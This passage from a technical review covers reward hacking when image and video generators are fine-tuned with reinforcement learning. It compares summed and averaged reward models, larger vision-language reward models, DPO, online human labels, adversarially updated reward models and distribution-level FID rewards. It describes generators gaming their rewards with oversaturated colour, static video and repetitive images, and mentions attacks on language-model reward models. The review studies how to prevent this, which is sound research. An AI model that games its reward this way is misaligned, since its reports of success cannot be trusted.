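Pairwise judging is slower than ordinary scoring because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of images. Eight images make 28 pairs, and 16 make 120. On four H800 GPUs reserved for the reward model, computing the reward for groups of eight took 7 seconds per training step, compared with 3 seconds for ordinary scoring. For groups of 16, it took 22 seconds, compared with 5.

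The method also tolerated random errors. When the researchers reversed 10% of the judge's decisions, the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Reward hacking depends on systematic errors, though, and this test is weak evidence about those. If the judge always chooses the more saturated image in a pair, the most saturated image gets the highest win rate, and the generator learns to add colour.

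### Adding rewards together

The simplest combination is a weighted sum. In 2023, Clark and colleagues trained a generator on

10·PickScore + 2·HPSv2 + 0.05·aesthetic score

The weights differ so much because the three rewards have gradients of very different lengths. Clark and colleagues tried a few settings and chose these by looking at the images.

They also trained separate LoRA weights for PickScore and HPSv2, then combined them as αθ_PickScore + βθ_HPSv2. Users can adjust α and β to change the balance between the two styles without further training. But images from the combined weights were both more saturated and more detailed than the original generator's, so the mixture kept the tendencies of both rewards.

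More recent work often combines a preference model with a reward for matching the prompt. This helps most when the second reward penalises the damage that the first one causes. In *Pref-GRPO*'s experiments, training on HPSv2 alone lowered FLUX.1-dev's UniGenBench score from 61.30 to 58.77. Adding CLIP raised it to 61.81, slightly above the untuned generator's score, and reduced oversaturation without eliminating it.

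Chen and colleagues added CLIP to HPSv2.1 and got mixed results for variety:

| Training and reward | HPSv2.1 | Face similarity | Style coverage | Tonal variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
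| DanceGRPO, HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.344 |

Adding CLIP restored the variety of faces for both methods. Style and tone remained less varied than in the untuned generator, and DanceGRPO's style coverage got slightly worse.

The table also allows a fairer test of D²-Align, because Flow-GRPO with both rewards reached the same HPSv2.1 score (0.343) as D²-Align trained on HPSv2.1 alone. At that score, D²-Align had nearly twice the style coverage (0.253 against 0.133), so its advantage doesn't come only from optimising the proxy reward less.

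*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) combined a preference model with an object check. Like TDPO-R, it uses a critic, but this one starts as a copy of the generator and works directly on the noisy latents. The critic predicts each reward separately because the rewards have different scales.

When they trained on GenEval's check alone, the generator drew the requested objects but simplified or omitted the background. Adding HPSv2.1 produced richer scenes. Reward hacking started later and was less severe, but with enough training the generator still came to rely on shortcuts, so they also recommend early stopping.

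Combining the rewards also slowed progress on each one. After 300 rounds of training with the method, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.976 on GenEval when GenEval was the only reward, and 0.364 on HPSv2.1 when HPSv2.1 was the only reward. When it trained on both rewards and CLIP together, it scored 0.924 on GenEval and 0.313 on HPSv2.1.

Liang and colleagues also doubt that a KL penalty prevents reward hacking. Their generators showed similar hacking with and without the penalty once they reached similar rewards, so the penalty seemed mainly to delay it. This conflicts with Liu and colleagues' results for Flow-GRPO, where the penalised generator reached the same GenEval score with much better image quality. The results may differ because Liu and colleagues used an automatic quality measure, while Liang and colleagues described the kinds of damage they saw, or because of the strength of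 the penalty and the length of training.

Combining a win rate with an ordinary score may be safer than combining two scores. When *Pref-GRPO* added a CLIP reward to its win rates, the UniGenBench score rose from 69.46 to 70.02 and PickScore fell from 23.02 to 22.86. The paper found no obvious reward hacking.

### Why shared errors survive averaging

Averaging reward models reduces only the errors on which they differ. Suppose each of n reward models has an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is k. The variance of the average error is

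σ²·( k + (1 − k)/n )

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same. If k is 0.8, averaging two models reduces the variance by only 10%, and averaging more models can't reduce it by more than 20%.

The formula for regressional Goodhart gives the effect of averaging on selection. If true quality and a single model's error have equal variance, quality accounts on average for 50% of a difference in score. Averaging two models with independent errors raises this share to 67%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging two models raises it to only 53%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 56%.

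Popular reward models are likely to share errors. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, share a backbone and a low input resolution. If a deformed finger disappears when the image is shrunk, it can't lower either score or their average. HPSv2 and the LAION predictor did no better than guessing in Hong and colleagues' test on broken objects, so training a generator on the average of these two would do little to make it draw objects correctly.

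An experiment by Kim and Sim is consistent with this argument. With ReFL, training on HPSv2 and PickScore together gave a held-out ImageReward score of 1.197, and adding the aesthetic score, which also uses a CLIP backbone, gave 1.198. The aesthetic score's small weight in the sum may also explain why it made so little difference.

Penalising disagreement between reward models doesn't catch errors they all share. If two reward models both give 0.9 to a picture of a six-fingered hand, the variance is zero and TextNorm's penalty has no effect. GARDO's check has the same limitation.

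Optimisation can also amplify the effect of errors that the reward models share. If an image exploits a flaw in only one model, the other may give it a low score and cancel the gain, but exploiting a shared flaw raises both scores and so becomes the easiest way to increase the total. Adding a reward model that detects a different kind of fault, as ArtifactReward does, should therefore help more than adding another general preference model with the same backbone.

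### Using a larger reward model

Larger reward models might simply make fewer errors. *RewardDance* tests this with vision-language models of 1 to 26 billion parameters. The model receives the prompt, a new image, a reference image and instructions for comparing them. The reward is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new image is better:

r = P( "yes" | new image, reference image, prompt, instructions )

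The original generator makes up to 16 images per prompt, and the reward model compares them to choose the best as references. The researchers then trained generators with ReFL, and people checked whether the finished images contained the main elements of 240 prompts. Seedream 3.0 is an image generator from ByteDance. The accuracy figures cover older public comparisons from the ImageReward and HPS data sets.

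| Reward model | Accuracy on older comparisons | FLUX.1-dev, prompt match | Seedream 3.0, prompt match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Reward model size made a large difference for Seedream but a much smaller one for FLUX, which achieved most of its gain with the smallest reward model. In video generation, the trained version's lead over the original Seedance 1.0 in human judgements also rose, from 28 percentage points with the smallest reward model to 49 with the largest.

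The format of the reward also affected the results. With an 8-billion-parameter reward model, FLUX.1-dev scored 70.8 for prompt match when the reward was an ordinary numerical score, 71.6 when it was the reward model's probability of answering "yes" without a reference image, and 73.0 when a reference image was added. Training the reward model to explain its decisions raised Seedream's result from 81.6 to 83.6.

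These human checks are good evidence that larger reward models teach generators to follow prompts better. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the evaluators checked whether the images contained the requested content. An oversaturated picture that contained everything in the prompt could still get full marks.

The claim that large reward models resist hacking rests on the spread of rewards late in training. With the smaller models, the rewards for different images became nearly equal, which the researchers interpret as mode collapse. With the 26-billion-parameter model, the rewards stayed spread out. But a wide spread of rewards doesn't show that the images are varied. A larger reward model may give similar images more widely separated rewards, or the generator may still be producing some bad images. Measuring the distance between images, or testing the generators on DivGenBench,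 would show more directly whether the images are varied.

Even the largest model is still weak on unfamiliar images. Its 80.9% accuracy on data it didn't train on is a clear improvement, but its choice differed from people's on about one pair in five. Those pairs came from ordinary generators, but fine-tuning can produce images unlike any that annotators have compared. The attacks on language reward models described earlier succeeded even against one with 340 billion parameters, so size alone is unlikely to protect a frozen reward model from a generator that keeps changing.

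## Updating the reward model or training without one

The remedies so far leave the reward model's weights fixed, so it can't learn from images created after annotators labelled its training data. Developers can instead keep training the reward model alongside the generator, or train the generator directly on the human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### Training on the comparisons themselves

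As shown earlier, the best generator under a KL penalty satisfies r(x) = β·log( p*(x) / p_ref(x) ) + β·log Z. Conversely, any generator p is the best one under this penalty for the reward β·log( p(x) / p_ref(x) ) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, puts this implied reward into the usual loss for training a reward model. If people preferred image w to image l, the loss is

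L = −log σ( β·log( p_θ(w) / p_ref(w) ) − β·log( p_θ(l) / p_ref(l) ) )

Researchers first used DPO on language models, and Wallace and colleagues adapted it to images in 2023 as Diffusion-DPO. Since these probabilities are hard to compute for a diffusion model, Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. It adds noise to both images, has the generator and a frozen reference model predict that noise, and computes each squared error e. In outline, the loss becomes

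L = −log σ( k·[ ( e_ref(w) − e_θ(w) ) − ( e_ref(l) − e_θ(l) ) ] )

where k is proportional to β. Suppose the reference model's error is 0.50 on both images, and the generator's is 0.48 on the preferred one and 0.53 on the rejected one. The bracket is 0.02 + 0.03, or 0.05. With k = 20, the loss is −log σ(1), or 0.31. Errors of 0.51 and 0.56 would give exactly the same loss, so a generator can do well on it while getting worse at denoising both images.

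An update takes little compute because it requires no sampling and no reward model. But the comparisons are fixed, like a frozen reward model's weights. Diffusion-DPO used 851,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, according to *HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Those pairs show what older generators did well and badly, so if training introduces a new fault, such as oversaturated skin, no pair penalises it. Overoptimisation can also occur without a separate reward model, as the language-model results mentioned earlier show.

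*SAIL* (2026) adds new training images without collecting new human labels. It first trains Stable Diffusion 1.5 or XL with Diffusion-DPO on a small set of human comparisons. The tuned generator then makes new images, SAIL ranks them by the generator's own implied reward, and training continues on that ranking. The images come from the current generator, but the rankings still derive from the original labels, so an error in the implied reward can carry over from round to round.

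Su and colleagues compare DPO with their own method, CoRe, which keeps retraining a reward model. All the results come from testing Wan2.1, a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on the automatic benchmark VBench. SIPO is a later variant of DPO.

| Training | Total | Quality | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.96 | 84.92 | 80.10 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 84.41 | 85.32 | 80.44 |
| SIPO | 84.78 | 85.73 | 81.02 |
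| CoRe | 84.92 | 85.40 | 82.20 |

CoRe's lead in total score is doubtful. VBench normally gives the quality score four times the weight of the semantic score, and the totals for SIPO and the untuned generator follow this weighting. With the same weighting, CoRe's total would be 84.76, just below SIPO's.

Su and colleagues also trained the generator against a frozen reward model. After 500 updates, the average of six VBench quality measures had fallen from 81.4 to 80.6. On this generator, DPO looks better than a frozen reward model and about as good as an updated one. However, this kind of frozen model is unusually easy to exploit, for reasons explained below.

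### Fresh labels on the generator's current images

HERO, the method of Hiranaka and colleagues, collects human judgements of the generator's own images during training. Most of their experiments went like this:

1. Generate 64 images for one prompt. A person marks each as good or bad and picks the single best.
2. Train a small network to place the good images close to the best one in its feature space, and the bad ones far away.
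3. Score each image by its similarity to the best one, and update the generator with DDPO.
4. Start the next batch from noise close to the starting noise of the good images, and ask the person again.

Eight rounds require 512 labels, which take a person about 43 minutes at five seconds each. By the earlier estimate, a person scoring images in place of the reward model in a small DDPO run would need 40 to 70 hours.

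The share of correct images rose from 35% to 81% for "photo of one blue rose in a vase", from 42% to 75% for a black cat sitting inside a cardboard box, and from 41% to 99.5% for mountains seen from a train window. For the mountains, having GPT-4 rewrite the prompt was enough to reach 94%. On a harder task, drawing a normal hand, Hiranaka and colleagues raised the share from 12% to 34% with 1,152 labels. D3PO, an earlier method that uses online human feedback in a DPO-style loss, needed about 5,000 labels to reach 33%.

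HERO should be hard to hack for long, because the scoring network gets new labels every round and a person would notice a strange batch. Hiranaka and colleagues didn't test this directly, and the people who gave the labels also judged the results. Relying on the single best image is a weak point. When every new batch started from that image's noise, results on the cat prompt varied a lot between runs early in training, and the average success rate ended at 71%. HERO trains on one prompt at a time and uses the saved starting noise to generate the final images, but the training can carry over to other prompts. After training on one prompt to avoid nudity, the share of safe images on 14 other risky prompts rose from 57.5% to 87.0%.

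Collecting new comparisons in a few large rounds, and retraining the reward model after each, is more practical for a general-purpose generator. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated this outside image generation, using a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human labellers. Overoptimisation shrank with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. This fits Gao and colleagues' estimate that k rounds add β·d·log k to the gold score, by which going from three rounds to nine adds only as much as going from one to three. Restarting from the original model in each round was the most robust approach, but it limited how far optimisation could go.

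### Reward models that train against the generator

A reward model can also stay current without new human labels. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Image as Its Own Reward*, turn it into a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated images from a set of good examples. With PickScore as the starting point, their method, Adv-GRPO, works as follows:

1. Qwen-Image, a stronger generator, makes eight reference images for each prompt.
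2. Stable Diffusion 3, the generator in training, makes 16 images per prompt. PickScore scores them, and GRPO updates the generator.
3. If the average score of the generated images passes that of the reference images, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking. It then trains the last two layers of PickScore's image encoder to score the reference images higher and the generated ones lower.
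4. The generator continues training against the changed PickScore.

Adv-GRPO and ordinary Flow-GRPO both raised PickScore from 21.70 to about 22.8, but 12 expert evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's for quality 70% of the time. Some of PickScore's bias remained, however. The evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's images to the untuned generator's for aesthetics but judged their quality to be worse.

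Mao and colleagues got better results without PickScore. They added a small head to DINOv2, a frozen image encoder, and trained the head to recognise the reference images. They updated the head ten times for every generator update. For aesthetics, evaluators preferred the tuned generator's images to the untuned generator's 72% of the time. For quality, they preferred them to images from Flow-GRPO with PickScore 93.5% of the time. The GenEval score rose from 0.61 to 0.69. Measured by DINO similarity, as few as 200 reference images worked about as well as 1,000.

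The reference images came from Qwen-Image, so part of the gain probably comes from a weaker generator learning to imitate a stronger one. Imitation doesn't explain all of the gain, because evaluators preferred the DINOv2 version to a generator fine-tuned with supervised learning more than 70% of the time. The comparison with a KL penalty is less convincing. Flow-GRPO with the penalty scored only 0.80 on text rendering in Mao and colleagues' experiments, but 0.92 in Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so Mao and colleagues' penalty may have been too strong.

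CoRe applies a similar idea to video, with a reward head that reads the generator's own internal features. Su and colleagues first froze this head. With no other safeguard, the videos blurred by about update 15 and collapsed by update 100. Adding the ordinary denoising loss slowed the damage, but over 1,000 updates VBench's measure of motion still fell from 68 to 28 while the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74. Separate reward models such as PickScore may take longer to exploit, because they don't share the generator's features and their gradient has to pass through a decoder.

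CoRe makes ten updates to the head for each update of the generator. The head learns from a newly generated video and from two data-set videos for the same prompt, one better than the other:

L = −log σ( r_better − r_generated ) − 0.5·log σ( r_better − r_worse )

The second term is included because a network trained only to separate real videos from generated ones can rely on trivial artefacts and learn nothing about quality. The generator is then trained to match the better video's score, with no benefit from exceeding it. Two further terms keep the generator's features close to that video's and preserve its ability to denoise ordinary videos. A full run takes about 8 GPU-hours and needs no new labels.

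Updating the head alone was not enough. When Su and colleagues trained the generator toward a fixed high score, without the term that keeps its features close to the better video's, the motion measure rose to between 84 and 90, then fell to between 17 and 19. The videos had become almost static, which raises VBench's scores for consistency between frames.

With the full objective, the reported motion score is 87 and the six quality measures average 84.1, compared with 81.4 for the untuned generator. But the appendix, which lists the scores for every run, shows two runs with this objective that average only 81.0 and 81.4. Imaging quality, VBench's term for sharpness and related qualities, fell in all of these results. CoRe seems to prevent the collapse, but the evidence that it improves the videos overall is weak.

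Adversarial training can also fail because the discriminator learns too slowly. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains reasoning models rather than image generators, warns that one discriminator update per generator update gives noisy rewards that are easy to hack. Its method updates the discriminator several times per generator update, mixes in samples from earlier rounds, and caps extreme rewards.

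A changing reward model also makes training harder to follow. CoRe's scores for real and generated videos both stay near 0.55, so a flat reward curve could mean steady improvement or none. Two runs of the same method end up with different reward models, so researchers can compare them only with outside measures or human votes. *HPSv3++* and the SRPO method of Shen and colleagues avoid this by keeping the reward model's weights fixed and changing its inputs.

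### Scoring a set of images

Every reward described so far judges images one at a time or in pairs, so a generator can score well by making the same good image repeatedly. In *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (ICML 2026), Li, Xu and colleagues instead reward a whole set of images for resembling a set of real ones. Their reward is the negative of FID, the distance described earlier between the two sets' features.

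FID usually takes 50,000 images, and a single number for all of them would say little about which ones helped. The method therefore changes a small part of a set at a time:

1. Generate 5,000 images, spread evenly over the classes.
2. Replace 50 of them at random with new images of the same classes.
3. Compute the FID of the changed set, and give its negative to all 50 new images as their reward.
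4. Repeat with other groups of 50, and update the generator with a policy gradient, using only the best quarter of the samples.
5. Generate a fresh set of 5,000 every ten updates.

The one-feature version of FID shows how this protects variety. Suppose the real images have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the generated images have the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.8. The FID is 0.04. Replacing a random 1% of the generated images with unusual ones, half at 2 and half at −2, lowers it to 0.032. Replacing them with typical images at 0 raises it to 0.042. The same unusual images would raise the FID of a set that was already too varied.

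Li and colleagues trained SiT, a flow model that makes images of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its FID improved from 8.30 to 5.77 in about 20 hours on 16 GPUs. A distance based on DINOv2 features, which the training didn't use, also improved, from 230 to 165. Training the same generator on ImageReward until the reward stopped rising gave an FID of 34.26 and produced repetitive images and strange rainbow patterns.

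The comparison with ImageReward favours the new method because it scores both by the quantity that the new method optimises. The example pictures also support the new method, but people didn't vote on them. The network that computes the features for FID is also frozen, so a generator could still learn to match those features in ways that people don't value. Matching real photographs is also a different goal from making images that people like better. The experiments used class labels instead of written prompts, and extending the method to prompts would require suitable real images for whatever users might ask for.

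The results also depended on the training settings. A set of 7,500 images gave worse results than a set of 5,000 or even 2,500. Training with a noisy sampler brought little gain when the generator then ran with a deterministic one. Li and colleagues avoided this mismatch with a method that needs no noisy sampling. They used the same reward to choose how to average eight saved checkpoints of another generator, EDM2, which lowered the FID of its smallest version from 3.74 to 3.52.

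### What developers of released generators report

Developers of released generators use both reward models and direct training on comparisons. ByteDance's *Seedream 2.0* (2025) describes training on human feedback, including the preference data, reward model and feedback learning. The *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes scaling up a reward model based on a vision-language model. *RewardDance* tested this approach on the same generator.

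The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, combined the two approaches. Annotators picked the best and worst of several images for each prompt, and the team trained the generator on these pairs with DPO. It then used GRPO with a KL penalty. The generator's GenEval score rose from 0.87 to 0.91 over the reinforcement learning stage, but this comparison doesn't separate the effects of DPO and GRPO.

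The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) also uses DPO. Annotators rated six images per prompt from 1 to 5. The developers discarded the 3s and paired images rated 4 or 5 with those rated 1 or 2. Both teams labelled images from their own generators, so their comparisons were more up to date than Pick-a-Pic's when training began. The LongCat developers also tried several rounds of DPO and credit DPO with far fewer badly flawed images.

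The newest of these accounts, the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), describes separate reward models for aesthetics, prompt match, portraits, editing instructions and the consistency of edited images. The developers reweight these rewards during GRPO to avoid over-optimising any one of them. Between rounds, an automated system collects failures from tests and user feedback, decides whether each one calls for new training data, a better prompt or a change to the rewards, and starts the next round. The report's description of reinforcement learning mentions reweighting the reward models but not retraining them. Reweighting can reduce the influence of a reward model that the generator has started to exploit, but it can't correct an error that all the reward models share.
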